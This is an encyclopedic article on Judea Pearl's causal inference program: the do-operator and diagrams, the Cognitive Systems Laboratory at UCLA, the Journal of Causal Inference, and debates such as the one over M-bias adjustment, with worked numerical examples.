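# Judea Pearl's laboratory, journal and teaching award for causal inference

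## What Pearl means by a causal revolution

Judea Pearl is an Israeli-American computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest distinction in computer science. He argues that science lacked a proper mathematical language for cause and effect until a few decades ago, and he calls the arrival of that language and its spread through the sciences a "causal revolution". Besides papers and books, he has had three other means of promoting this view: the Cognitive Systems Laboratory at UCLA, the *Journal of Causal Inference*, and a teaching prize awarded by the American Statistical Association (ASA). Other people also built the field, some of them much earlier and in a different notation, and much of the debate about Pearl is over how much they had left to do.

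Pearl trained as an electrical engineer and came to the study of causation late. In the 1980s he worked on Bayesian networks, graphs that let a computer reason about many uncertain quantities by recording which are irrelevant to which. In The Peterman Post's 2026 podcast interview *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl recalled that experts who drew these networks always pointed the arrows from cause to effect, such as from disease to fever, and judged badly when they had to reason from effect to cause. Probability theory doesn't explain that preference. Pearl had believed that probability was enough to capture human reasoning, but decided he had been wrong.

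### Two notations

Causal inference means working out what an action or treatment does from data combined with stated assumptions. The difficulty is that seeing a variable take a value is different from making it take that value. Rain is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring on rain. In standard probability notation, P(rain | barometer = low) is the probability of rain when the barometer reads low. Pearl uses the do-operator to represent interventions. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y if someone set X to x, and P(rain | do(barometer = low)) equals P(rain).

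To calculate with the do-operator, an analyst needs a model. Pearl prefers the causal diagram, also called a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect. To find the result of do(X = x), the analyst deletes every arrow into X, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, then fixes X at x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In an interview on the history of the field, Pearl (2022), in *Causal Inference*, credits this operation to Strotz and Wold, who in 1960 "wiped out" equations from an economic model to simulate price fixing, and to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who in 1991 turned it into the removal of arrows.

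The rival notation, potential outcomes, is older than Pearl's. Jerzy Neyman introduced it in 1923 to analyze experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 to non-experimental data. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both, so researchers need an assumption to infer the outcomes they did not see. They usually assume *ignorability*, which means that among patients who are alike on certain measured variables, the treatment a patient got is independent of the two potential outcomes. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, treat potential outcomes, structural equations (the algebraic form of Pearl's models) and diagrams as closely related languages, and note that the first two are formally equivalent under common assumptions. Pearl agrees, and compares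 the choice to solving a geometry problem in polar or Cartesian coordinates.

In either notation, the standard obstacle is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes their association differ from the treatment's effect. Researchers usually deal with it by adjustment, which means comparing treated and untreated groups within levels of other variables and then averaging the results over those levels.

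### The kidney-stone data

A 1986 medical study, recounted in Léon Bottou's *Confounding*, compared ways of removing kidney stones in a group of London hospitals between 1972 and 1985. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives the figures for two of them, open surgery (treatment A) and removal through a puncture in the skin (treatment B).

| Stones | A: successes | B: successes |
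|---|---|---|
| Small (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Treatment A does better than B on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. A does worse in the bottom row because three quarters of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, while three quarters of B's had small ones.

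Adjustment gives both treatments the same mix of cases. Of all 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, so the weights are 0.51 and 0.49:

P(success | do(A)) = (81/87 × 0.51) + (192/263 × 0.49) ≈ 0.475 + 0.358 ≈ 83.3%

P(success | do(B)) = (234/270 × 0.51) + (55/80 × 0.49) ≈ 0.442 + 0.337 ≈ 77.9%

A now leads by about five points. (The raw 78% for A comes from the same two success rates, weighted by A's own case mix, 0.25 and 0.75.)

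Here a patient should trust the adjusted figure, but the table alone can't show that. Suppose the same numbers came from a comparison of two drugs, A and B, and the two rows were patients whose blood pressure was low or high *after* treatment. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure leaves out part of the drug's effect, so the bottom row is the right one. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, draws diagrams for both kinds of story and points out that each can generate any table the other can. Data from more patients would therefore not help someone choose between the rows. That choice depends on knowledge about where the numbers came from, which the diagram records.

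Pearl shows that the rule of adjusting for whatever came before the treatment also fails. Suppose two hidden factors both influence some earlier variable, and one of them also affects the treatment while the other affects the outcome. Even if the hidden factors are unrelated, adjusting for their common effect makes them dependent, just as two independent coin flips become dependent once someone reveals that at least one landed tails. Pearl's back-door criterion says that adjusting for a single variable is sufficient if the treatment does not affect that variable and the variable blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow into the treatment.

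Stone size passes that test only if the diagram is right. If, for example, hospital care improved during the study's thirteen years while surgeons moved from one treatment to the other, the year of treatment would be a second confounder and the 83.3% figure would be wrong. Dong, Cai and Zhao also argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that some reversals have nothing to do with confounding, so this analysis would not cover them.

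### What statistics lacked

Statistics teachers have long shown students Simpson's paradox, usually to warn them that correlation is not causation, but according to Pearl they didn't explain which row of the table to believe. In *Turing Award Winner, Longtime ASA Member Talks Causal Inference*, a 2012 interview with the ASA's executive director, Ron Wasserstein, Pearl blamed a missing notation. He invited skeptics to write "The rooster crow does not cause the sun to rise" in the standard language of statistics. Joint probabilities can't express this, because crowing and sunrise do occur together. The do-operator can express it in one line: P(sunrise | do(crow)) = P(sunrise | do(silence)). Even Ronald Fisher, who invented the randomized experiment, argued for it without a symbol to distinguish experimental findings from observational ones. Pearl said statisticians could manage without such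 notation because they kept their causal assumptions in their heads, but computer scientists have to spell theirs out because a robot will otherwise draw outrageous conclusions.

This seems a fair criticism of probability theory but a less fair one of statisticians. Neyman's 1923 notation can express the rooster example. The sun rises in both potential outcomes, so Y(crow) = Y(silence). The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing causal diagrams by about 1920, as Pearl always acknowledges. For the next half century, the field lacked people who used a causal language more than it lacked the language itself. Statisticians applied Neyman's notation only to experiments until Rubin extended it, and Wright's critics accused him of trying to derive causation from correlation.

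Pearl also complained that teaching lagged behind research. By 2012 papers on causal inference were multiplying at the statisticians' main annual conference, while textbooks still left the subject out. He blamed a tradition that had labeled causality informal and controversial, which made instructors fear questions they could not answer. Cinelli and colleagues support his account of the earlier period, and their support carries more weight because one of them, Guido Imbens, is a leading figure in the potential-outcomes tradition. They write that as recently as the 1990s, statistics departments offered no courses devoted to causal inference. Imbens and Rubin taught the first course they know of that covered both experiments and observational studies, at Harvard in 1996. They also quote the economist Daniel McFadden, who advised in a Nobel lecture that "it is best to avoid the language of causality".

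### Going past the experts

*The Book of Why*, which Pearl wrote with the science journalist Dana Mackenzie, appeared in 2018, with a second edition in 2025. It explains the technical work to general readers and presents a history in which statistics neglects causation for most of a century. Pearl told Wasserstein (2018), in *Judea Pearl*, that his "unofficial" reason for seeking that audience was to stir up rebellion among rank-and-file statisticians. He said the ASA prize had met his expectations, and the material that came with it had made it easier to bring causal inference into graduate courses. But undergraduate classes had not changed, nor had the minds of senior academics too busy to look into the "hype". He said the book was now producing "a mass uprising of common sense", which thirty years of scholarly discussion with leading statisticians had failed to do.

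Pearl expected students' questions to change the curriculum. An instructor presents Simpson's paradox, and a student who has read the book asks which table to use. Pearl did not believe any instructor could in good faith dodge the question once the class suspected that the answer takes only a few lines. This is plausible, but Pearl offered it as a prediction, without evidence that it was happening.

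In the same conversation he predicted, more boldly, that the revolution's largest practical effect would be to erode the supremacy of randomized trials, because researchers could now draw defensible causal conclusions from observational data. That has not happened so far. In 2025, Cinelli and colleagues still called randomization the gold standard and described it as spreading, with large technology companies running hundreds of thousands of experiments a year.

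### The quarrel over the word

On his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2018), Pearl admitted that he had risked sounding "pretentious" by calling this development a "Causal Revolution", but defended the choice as necessary.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, thought the idea of a causal revolution was unfair to everyone who had come before. In *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Gelman (2019) disputed the book's promotional copy, which claims that a calculus by "Pearl and others" now lets scientists say whether a drug cured an illness or how much worse global warming makes a heat wave. He was "pretty sure" scientists could do so without Pearl's help. The book says statistics became a "model-blind data reduction enterprise", which Gelman, who had spent thirty years building statistical models, called "bullshit". The book also thanks three scholars for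 "ushering social science into the age of causation", which he considered a gratuitous insult to earlier social scientists. But he praised the book's examples and agreed that statistics courses spend too little time on where assumptions come from.

Pearl (2019) replied in *More on Gelman's views of causal inference* that regression, machine learning and the rest of the statistical toolkit cannot solve any causal problem, because they cannot represent causal assumptions. Gelman agreed that assumptions are needed. He said he had meant the toolkit to include the assumptions that researchers like Rubin and Imbens state when they use these methods.

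That left a narrower disagreement about the step between assumptions and data, which Pearl calls identification. In this step, one derives from the assumptions which quantity, if any, to estimate. Pearl accuses the potential-outcomes school of skipping it by assuming ignorability because it lets them use their usual methods, not because they have reason to believe it. Gelman, who had always said identification was necessary, rejected the charge. Pearl granted that scientists had answered causal questions before, "by trial and error, but not by mathematical analysis".

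In the kidney stone example, someone working with potential outcomes would assume ignorability among patients with stones of the same size, then do the same calculation and get 83.3% and 77.9%. The advantage of diagrams is that they make it easier to argue about whether stone size is the right thing to adjust for, and they can reveal other ways to reach an answer when no adjustment will work. Pearl challenged Gelman's readers to use potential outcomes to work out how education affects salary if education affects skill and skill alone determines salary. He reported that nobody tried. He also conceded that potential-outcomes researchers fail at such exercises "Not because they can't", but because nobody trained them to turn a story into formal assumptions. If so, the revolution is mainly a change in working habits, which is still a substantial claim but a smaller one than the claim on the book's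 publicity sheet.

Gelman has another doubt, which Pearl's reply does not address. He wrote in the discussion under the review that everything is connected to everything else in the problems he works on. He was talking about attempts to learn diagrams from data, but the doubt also applies to diagrams that people draw by hand, since a diagram with no missing arrows rules nothing out.

### The ladder and the machines

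Pearl applies the same argument to artificial intelligence. *The Book of Why* arranges questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs: association (what does seeing X suggest about Y?), intervention (what if I do X?) and counterfactuals (what if I had done otherwise?). Answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or higher. In 2018 Pearl held that machine learning had not passed the first rung. After GPT-4 came out, his co-author Mackenzie (2023) asked in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether that had changed. Pearl said it had, because the training text contains what people already know about the upper rungs, but he still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. In the Peterman interview, described as recent in a Chinese news report of 9 August, 网易's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026), he held that language models summarize other people's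 models of the world and will not reach human-level general intelligence unless they are combined with causal reasoning. His test is to give a system raw data and some experiments to run, without articles from the Internet, and see whether it can do science. He thinks today's models would fail. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous open theorems and, working as agents, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The theorems do not bear on Pearl's test, since a proof needs no raw data. The agents come closer to it, because a program that changes some code, runs it and looks at the result is intervening, and so gathers second-rung information that nobody wrote down for it. When the interviewer asked whether a fleet of experimenting robots might supply part of what is missing, Pearl replied, "Sure, but I need to know how we do."

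## The Cognitive Systems Laboratory at UCLA

Pearl joined UCLA in 1970, but the Cognitive Systems Laboratory seems to have got its name several years later. Two UCLA reports that Pearl's student Antonio Leal wrote in June 1976 have ordinary engineering-school numbers, while one by Joseph Saleh from August 1979 has a number beginning with "CSL". All three are in the Bitsavers archive of old computing documents.

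Leal and Saleh worked on programs that interview a person about a decision. Leal's program drew a decision tree, in which every branch is an action or a chance event. In *GODDESS*, Pearl, Leal and Saleh (1980) explained why decision trees were awkward. Someone planning economic policy may not know the alternatives yet, and a tree offers no way to state that higher taxes add to unemployment whatever else happens. Their new program started from the user's goals and worked back to actions. For a complex problem such as pollution, they wrote, the first step should be to "explicate the underlying causal network". But the program only organized the user's opinions about what influences what, and had no method for working out an effect from data.

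### Staff and sponsors

Hector Geffner, who became Pearl's doctoral student in the mid-1980s, expected a laboratory and found "no more than a sign on the door of a secretary". He recalled in a 2010 volume of tributes to Pearl that the secretary's main job was to type Pearl's handwriting into the computer. *Artificial Intelligence Research at the University of California, Los Angeles* (Dyer, 1985) listed the laboratory as one of three AI groups on campus, but another, the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, got most of the money and students. Rina Dechter, who joined around the same time as Geffner, remembered Pearl giving a talk to four people, including herself and her husband. The group was still small decades later. *Professor Judea Pearl receives Alan Turing award for work on artificial intelligence* (Moskowitz, 2012) described it as Pearl and his students.

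The US military paid for much of the work. The Office of Naval Research supported *GODDESS* and, when Pearl won the Turing Award, announced in *Turing in Style* (2012) that it had sponsored much of his research over several decades. The laboratory's web page from the early 1990s lists six grants and gifts: two from the defense contractor Northrop and one each from Rockwell, ITT, the Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation. Later papers also acknowledge support from the National Institutes of Health.

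None of the six has causal inference as its main subject, though the ITT title mentions "causal networks". The Air Force grant was for networks of constraints, which are useful for scheduling and planning. Yet in the final report, Pearl (1994), in *Dynamic Constraint Networks*, counted the handling of causal statements among the main advances, and the publications include several on causal models. So money for practical machine reasoning also helped pay for the turn to causation. (The report was late. UCLA's contracts office told the Air Force that the delay was holding up another researcher's grant of $156,915.)

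### Search, then probability

Pearl's group first became known for its work on heuristic search. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding which option to try first. The A* algorithm, which Nils Nilsson helped invent elsewhere, looks for the shortest route by extending whichever partial route has the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance to go. If the estimate is never too high, the algorithm finds the shortest route. Pearl studied where such estimates come from. Nilsson recounts in *Questions and Answers* that Pearl's method was to remove some of the problem's constraints and solve the easier version. For example, without the rule that cars must stay on roads, the shortest route between two towns is a straight line, which is never longer than the real route.

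In the late 1970s Pearl turned to uncertainty. Designers of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, avoided probability because it seemed to need too many numbers. A full probability table for thirty yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries. A Bayesian network replaces the table with a product of small ones:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

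A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. If no variable has more than three parents, thirty variables need at most 240 numbers.

Pearl also needed a fast way to calculate with such a network. He drew on the psychologist David Rumelhart's 1976 argument that readers combine top-down and bottom-up inference. In Pearl's *belief propagation*, each variable receives messages from its parents about what to expect and from its children about what has been observed, multiplies them, and passes the result on. Suppose one patient in ten has flu, and fever occurs in 90% of flu patients and 20% of the others. When a patient has a fever, the message from "fever" to "flu" is 0.9 for flu and 0.2 for no flu. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.09 and 0.18, so the probability of flu rises from a tenth to a third.

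This gives exact answers on a network without loops. The British statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had been working on the same problem without knowing of Pearl, recalled that Pearl's early papers "came as a shock" and made him doubt that his group could add much. But in 1988 he and Steffen Lauritzen published a method for networks of any shape, which groups the variables into clusters that form a tree.

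The most important part of this work for causation was *d-separation*, a rule for determining from a diagram which variables should be independent. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two arrows do not meet head to head. It also blocks the path if two arrows meet head to head at a variable and the set contains neither that variable nor any of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they should be independent once the set's values are known. Researchers can therefore check a diagram's predictions against data. Pearl has called d-separation "a gift of the Gods" because he knows of no other bridge between causal assumptions and observations.

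### From probabilities to interventions

Pearl dates his conversion to two moments. He told the website StatisticsViews in an interview that the first came in the summer of 1990, when he and his student Tom Verma replaced the conditional probabilities in their networks with structural equations. A conditional probability might be that 90% of flu patients have a fever. A structural equation, such as fever = f(flu, U), describes how a patient's temperature results from flu and from U, which stands for everything unmeasured about that patient. Each equation represents a mechanism, which one can imagine changing while the others stay the same.

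The second moment was a 1991 lecture in Uppsala by Peter Spirtes, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. One of his slides showed arrows being removed from a diagram, and Pearl applied the same idea to structural equations by replacing the equation for X with X = x.

The same step made it possible to calculate counterfactuals, using a method that Pearl and his student Alex Balke set out in 1994. Suppose a patient took a drug and died. To work out whether she would have lived without it, one updates beliefs about her U based on what happened to her, changes the drug equation to "no drug", and recalculates the outcome. A probability table isn't enough to answer that question because it doesn't represent what stays the same about her in both cases.

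Pearl published the back-door criterion in 1993 and the *do-calculus* in 1994. The calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. The rules let an analyst ignore an observation, treat an action as an observation, and drop an action, respectively. Each rule applies only if d-separation holds in a copy of the causal diagram with certain arrows deleted. If repeated use of the rules removes every "do", the resulting expression is an ordinary statistical quantity.

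One early result was the *front-door* formula. Suppose an unmeasured gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Nobody can adjust for it. But suppose also that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the gene does not affect tar except through smoking. Then the effect of smoking on tar is just the observed difference, since they have no common cause. The effect of tar on cancer requires adjustment for smoking, which blocks the path through the gene. Joining the two steps gives

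P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σₜ P(t | smoking) × Σₛ P(cancer | t, s) × P(s)

where t is tar or no tar and s is smoker or nonsmoker. The gene has dropped out. With invented cancer rates, the calculation looks like this:

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 15% | 9% |
| Nonsmokers | 11% | 5% |

In a hypothetical population, half the people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers have tar in their lungs. The raw cancer rates are 14.4% for smokers and 5.6% for nonsmokers. Averaged over smoking status, the rate is 13% with tar and 7% without. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 7% = 12.4%, and if nobody did, it would be 7.6%. Smoking therefore raises the rate by 4.8 points, and the gene accounts for the other 4 points of the raw 8.8-point gap. This calculation is wrong if smoking also causes cancer other than through tar.

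The rules could be used to check an answer but gave no procedure for finding one. Pearl compares this to integration in school calculus, where a student may know every trick and still not see which to use. Jin Tian, listed as Pearl's student on the user-edited genealogy Academic Tree, published a general condition with him in 2002. In 2006 Ilya Shpitser and Pearl went further with an algorithm that either returns a formula or reports failure. They also proved the calculus complete, meaning that when it fails, no other method can succeed without stronger assumptions, such as linear relationships.

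### What came from elsewhere

Pearl credits other researchers with much of the foundation. James Robins, an epidemiologist at Harvard, used potential outcomes in 1986 to derive a formula for predicting the effect of a sequence of treatments. Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines derived the same formula from diagrams in 1991. Pearl contributed a way to handle diagrams with hidden common causes, and he and Robins extended the back-door criterion to sequences of treatments in 1995. Joseph Halpern at Cornell supplied a complete set of axioms for counterfactuals.

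Credit is harder to divide for work on direct and indirect effects, such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure. Robins and Sander Greenland defined these effects in words in 1992 and concluded that even experiments could not identify them. Pearl put the definitions into equations in 2001 and found conditions under which the effects could be identified. Robins did not accept that this settled the matter, because the conditions include assumptions about what would happen to the same person in two incompatible situations, which no experiment can check. Pearl concedes that such assumptions are unverifiable but says people rely on them all the time.

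### Reports and greetings

Pearl's 1995 paper introducing causal diagrams to statisticians nearly went unpublished. By his account, the statistician Philip Dawid overruled every negative reviewer to publish it in the journal *Biometrika*. The laboratory could bypass such reviewers by releasing its work as numbered technical reports, which anyone can download. The numbers run from R-196 in April 1993 to R-523 in October 2022, or about eleven a year. Pearl attributes the practice to computer science culture, in which a doctoral student needs eight or more papers at first-rate conferences to get an academic job, and journals are too slow. Most of the reports later became journal articles, but the "juicy ones", which contain heresies or attacks on revered figures, did not. Readers therefore can't tell from an R-number whether a report has passed peer review.

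Pearl advertised the reports himself. In *papers available* (1998), an email to researchers on uncertainty in AI, he gave the purpose of each in a line. One paper was meant to show epidemiologists that graphs could answer questions they were "eager but afraid to ask". Anyone without a good internet connection could get paper copies from his assistant, Kaoru Mulvihill. Pearl later used the Causality blog for these announcements instead. In *Message from Judea Pearl* (2010), he announced reports R-357 to R-361 there and invited objections.

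The Causality blog's seasonal "greetings" were longer. The greeting of 10 February 2012, signed by Pearl, opens with debates then in progress. Pearl had questioned the use of principal stratification, a method that groups patients by how they would respond under each treatment. Eight people had replied in a biostatistics journal, and he asked for further comments before writing his rejoinder. He also answered Martin Lindquist and Michael Sobel, who had warned that diagrams can produce incorrect causal conclusions. He told readers that his reply proved them wrong, and he called their preferred notation "Arrow-Phobic". For four months he had also been debating on an email list for users of structural equation models, where another member was taking novices through one of his chapters page by page.

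Four new reports followed. One, R-386, concerns variables that strongly influence the treatment but barely affect the outcome. Adjusting for such a variable may magnify the bias from hidden confounders, even though it can seem sensible. The report found that with several such variables, the bias can grow faster than adjustment reduces it.

The rest of the greeting listed events and resources, including several from outside the laboratory. It promoted Pearl's tutorial at the statisticians' annual conference, the new *Journal of Causal Inference*, a workshop taught by Scheines and Joseph Ramsey of Carnegie Mellon, a philosophy conference in Kent and an introduction to the do-calculus by the writer Michael Nielsen. It also recommended DAGitty, a free program by Johannes Textor and colleagues that lists the smallest sets of variables sufficient for adjustment, and described it as an improvement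 on a program from the laboratory's own report series. A newcomer could have learned a lot from the greeting, but had to follow a link to read Lindquist and Sobel's side of the argument.

### The students and the laboratory in 2026

Some of the students became known for work outside causation. After three of Pearl's former students warned her that working with him was fun but impractical, Dechter first studied with Leonard Kleinrock, an Internet pioneer. She later switched to Pearl. In 1991 she, Itay Meiri and Pearl published an efficient method for finding a timetable that fits a set of facts about when events happen. The method influenced automated scheduling and robot planning, according to UCLA Samueli's *Professor Pearl Receives Classic AIJ Paper Award and Exceeds 100,000 Citations* (2020). Geffner wrote his thesis on conclusions that hold by default unless an exception applies, a subject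 Pearl knew little about when he agreed to it. Dan Geiger's 1990 dissertation, which the Mathematics Genealogy Project records, dealt with the logic of independence behind d-separation.

Elias Bareinboim, now an associate professor at Columbia University and head of its Causal Artificial Intelligence Lab, worked on applying results from one population to another. If Hawaii's population differs from that of Los Angeles only in age, researchers can estimate a treatment's effect in Hawaii by averaging the effects found at each age in a Los Angeles trial, weighted by Hawaii's age distribution. Bareinboim's algorithm handles harder cases, where the populations differ in several ways and the evidence comes from several studies. Karthika Mohan worked with Pearl and Tian on missing data, which can arise when people with high incomes decline to report them. A diagram that includes the reasons data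 are missing can show whether it is possible to recover the answer that complete data would give.

Pearl was an emeritus professor by 2012, so some of this work dates from after his formal retirement. UCLA Samueli's *Judea Pearl Named AI Pioneer by Boston Global Forum* (2026) gives his title as chancellor's professor emeritus. The laboratory's web page still lists him as director, Dechter and Adnan Darwiche as faculty associates, and Mulvihill as administrative assistant. Its sections for graduate students, research areas and grants are blank, probably because the page has been neglected and not because the laboratory is empty. The bibliography database DBLP lists two 2024 conference papers by Ang Li and Pearl. One extends the probability that a treatment caused an outcome to treatments and outcomes with more than two levels. The other does the same for the problem of choosing whom to treat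 when the aim is to find people who would respond only if treated.

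## The Journal of Causal Inference

On 31 August 2011, Pearl announced the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which was meant for the whole field. In *Fall-Greetings from the Causality Blog* (2011), he complained that discipline-specific journals "bury causal analysis" in the language of traditional statistics, which gives readers the false impression that routine methods such as regression can answer causal questions.

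The publisher was Berkeley Electronic Press, and Pearl expected the first issue that fall. The call for papers in It Is Only Theory's *New Journal* (2011) invited work "from across the range of rigorous causal paradigms". It also asked for essays on the field's history and philosophy, replies to published articles, and short notes on open controversies. The call was broader than the complaint suggested, since many of the people it addressed used regression for their causal work.

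The Berlin publisher De Gruyter released the first issue in June 2013, more than a year and a half late. In a July 2013 greeting on the Causality blog, Pearl promised printed copies at the statisticians' annual conference in Montreal and invited submissions on all aspects of causal analysis, "especially those deemed impossible".

### The editors

Judea Pearl started the journal with colleagues, so Mindscape's podcast page *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect* describes him more accurately, as "a founding editor", than Gelman's *new journal on causal inference* (2011), which announced that "Judea Pearl is starting" a journal. The economist Jeff Smith named Pearl and Jasjeet Sekhon, a political scientist at Berkeley, as two of the editors in econjeff's *New journal on causality* (2011). Smith hoped the journal would share knowledge between fields that were discussing the same problems separately,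 and thought it "too bad" that none of the editors was an economist.

The Journal of Causal Inference's 2015 masthead lists five editors-in-chief: Pearl, Sekhon, the political scientist Kosuke Imai, and Maya Petersen and Mark van der Laan of Berkeley's School of Public Health. Pearl was also the "responsible editor", with his UCLA office as the address. The editors-in-chief still included no economist, but the 38 associate editors included several, among them James Heckman and Alberto Abadie.

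Pearl and his colleagues did not pick only allies. One associate editor was Michael Sobel, whose warning about diagrams had provoked Pearl's "Arrow-Phobic" remark. Heckman was another opponent. Pearl (2023), in *Causal Inference (CI)*, dates their disagreement to 2007, when Heckman rejected the do-operator. But the masthead lacks the two best-known advocates of potential outcomes, Donald Rubin and Guido Imbens. (The Rubin on the list is Dan Rubin of the Food and Drug Administration.)

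### What it published

The contents are a better test of the promise than the masthead. According to EconPapers' *Journal of Causal Inference*, a listing from the economics database RePEc, the first issue had seven articles:

- Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán on treatments that come in several versions, as an operation does when surgeons differ.
- Romain Neugebauer and colleagues on osteoporosis drugs and irregular heartbeat.
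- Stuart Baker and Karen Lindeman on a case in which different study designs had given conflicting results.
- Van der Laan, Petersen and Wenjing Zheng on measuring the effect of a program with only two communities to compare.
- Elias Bareinboim and Pearl on deciding when experimental results carry over to another population.
- Peter Aronow and Joel Middleton on unbiased estimates from randomized experiments.
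- Pearl on linear models as a "microscope" for causal analysis.

Two of the seven papers came from Pearl's program, and he was an author of both. Editors were authors of three. In the journal's first two years, Pearl or van der Laan was an author of 12 of the 23 papers. That is a large share for a journal meant to serve everyone, though new journals often rely on their founders.

The table below gives a count from the listings at RePEc and EconPapers, leaving out corrections and papers that appear twice.

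| Years | Papers | With Pearl as an author |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 23 | 7 |
| 2015–16 | 27 | 5 |
| 2017–18 | 25 | 4 |
| 2019–20 | 30 | 2 |
| 2021–22 | 41 | 2 |
| 2023–24 | 54 | 1 |
| 2025 to mid-November 2026 | 61 | 0 |

The journal published between 10 and 17 papers a year until 2021, and has published between 25 and 31 a year since. Pearl wrote or co-wrote a fifth of the papers up to 2019 and hardly any after that.

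Most of the growth has been in estimation, which means getting an accurate number and a valid margin of error once the assumptions are settled. Van der Laan's group contributed many papers on *targeted learning*, which uses machine learning to predict outcomes and then corrects the predictions to suit the effect under study. Designs popular with economists also appear regularly, including regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the vote share that wins an election. Judging roughly by titles, about ten of the 61 papers from 2025 and 2026 are mainly about causal diagrams, structural models or learning causal structure from data.

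The journal therefore seems to have been open to all approaches, as promised, perhaps more open than Pearl would have liked. It has published a history of randomized assignment in the social sciences, a "trialogue" on causality and several papers by physicists about what data a diagram with hidden variables could produce. In 2026 it published a 50-page paper by Ambarish Chattopadhyay and Imbens on Neyman's approach to randomized experiments.

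### To adjust or not to adjust

In 2015 the journal published a dispute over advice that divides the two traditions. Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum recommend adjusting for every variable measured before treatment. Pearl's counterexample is a variable with two hidden causes, one that also affects the treatment and another that also affects the outcome. Epidemiologists call the error from adjusting for such a variable *M-bias* because the causal diagram looks like the letter M.

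The standard example comes from a study of smoking and lung cancer in which Rubin treated seat-belt use as a variable to adjust for. Pearl suggested that belt use reflects two hidden attitudes: respect for social norms, which also affects smoking, and concern for health and safety, which also affects the risk of cancer. Even if these attitudes are unrelated overall, belt wearers with little respect for norms will tend to care more about safety, because otherwise they would be less likely to wear a belt. So comparing smokers and nonsmokers with the same belt use means comparing people with different attitudes to health.

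Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out how large this bias is when all relationships are linear. Call the treatment T, the outcome Y, the measured variable M and the hidden causes U and W. Rescale each variable to have variance 1, and let the arrows have these strengths:

- a from U to T
- b from U to M
- c from W to M
- d from W to Y

Suppose the treatment has no effect. Then T and Y are uncorrelated, and a regression of Y on T alone gives the right answer, zero. But M has a correlation of ab with T and cd with Y, so adding M to the regression changes the coefficient on T to

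(0 − ab × cd) / (1 − (ab)²) = −abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

If all four strengths are 0.5, this is −0.0625 / 0.9375, or about −0.067. The treatment now appears to lower the outcome slightly, though it has no effect.

Because the bias contains a product of four numbers below 1, it shrinks quickly. It is about −0.008 when the strengths are 0.3 and −0.0016 when they are 0.2. Ding and Miratrix considered it very small in most of the range below 0.5, where they found it to be less than a twentieth of the weaker arrows involved. (The example with 0.5 throughout is at the edge of that range and fails this test, since a twentieth of 0.5 is 0.025.)

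They also doubted that exact M-structures are common. In the seat-belt example, income and family background probably influence both attitudes, and concern for health probably affects smoking directly. When the hidden causes are correlated, leaving M out also gives a biased estimate. If the correlation and all the path coefficients are 0.2, adjustment removes more than a quarter of the bias. The case for adjustment is stronger in a "butterfly" diagram, where M itself also affects treatment and outcome. With every coefficient at 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. They concluded that in linear systems, except in extreme cases, adjusting for everything measured before treatment is "a reasonable choice".

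In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Pearl (2015) accepted their analysis but not their conclusion. He compared M-bias with the confounding bias that adjustment is meant to remove when the hidden causes are correlated. By his figures, M-bias is 21% to 33% of the confounding bias when the relevant correlations are 0.2 to 0.3, and 94% to 137% when they are 0.6 to 0.7. He seems to have made an arithmetic error, because his formula gives 20% to 30% and 69% to 92%, but the two biases are still comparable at the upper end, as he said.

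His second objection was that Ding and Miratrix had mostly looked at positive correlations, for which M-bias and confounding partly cancel. If the product of b, c and the correlation between the hidden causes is negative, the two biases add up, and adjustment makes matters worse. Pearl saw no reason to expect positive correlations to be more common in nature (more police, for example, are associated with less crime). He wanted researchers to learn to spot M-bias in their diagrams and decide case by case whether to adjust.

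Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, agreed that M-bias can be large in the cases he described, and that they should have discussed negative products. But Pearl had compared the bias from adjusting in one situation with the bias from not adjusting in another. Within the same situation, they found that even the worst combination of signs usually increases the bias by less than a fifth. A negative product also requires the odd combination of two hidden causes that tend to go together but push M in opposite directions. They had found no such case among the published examples. They still thought that, in an uncertain world, adjustment is "more likely to help than hurt".

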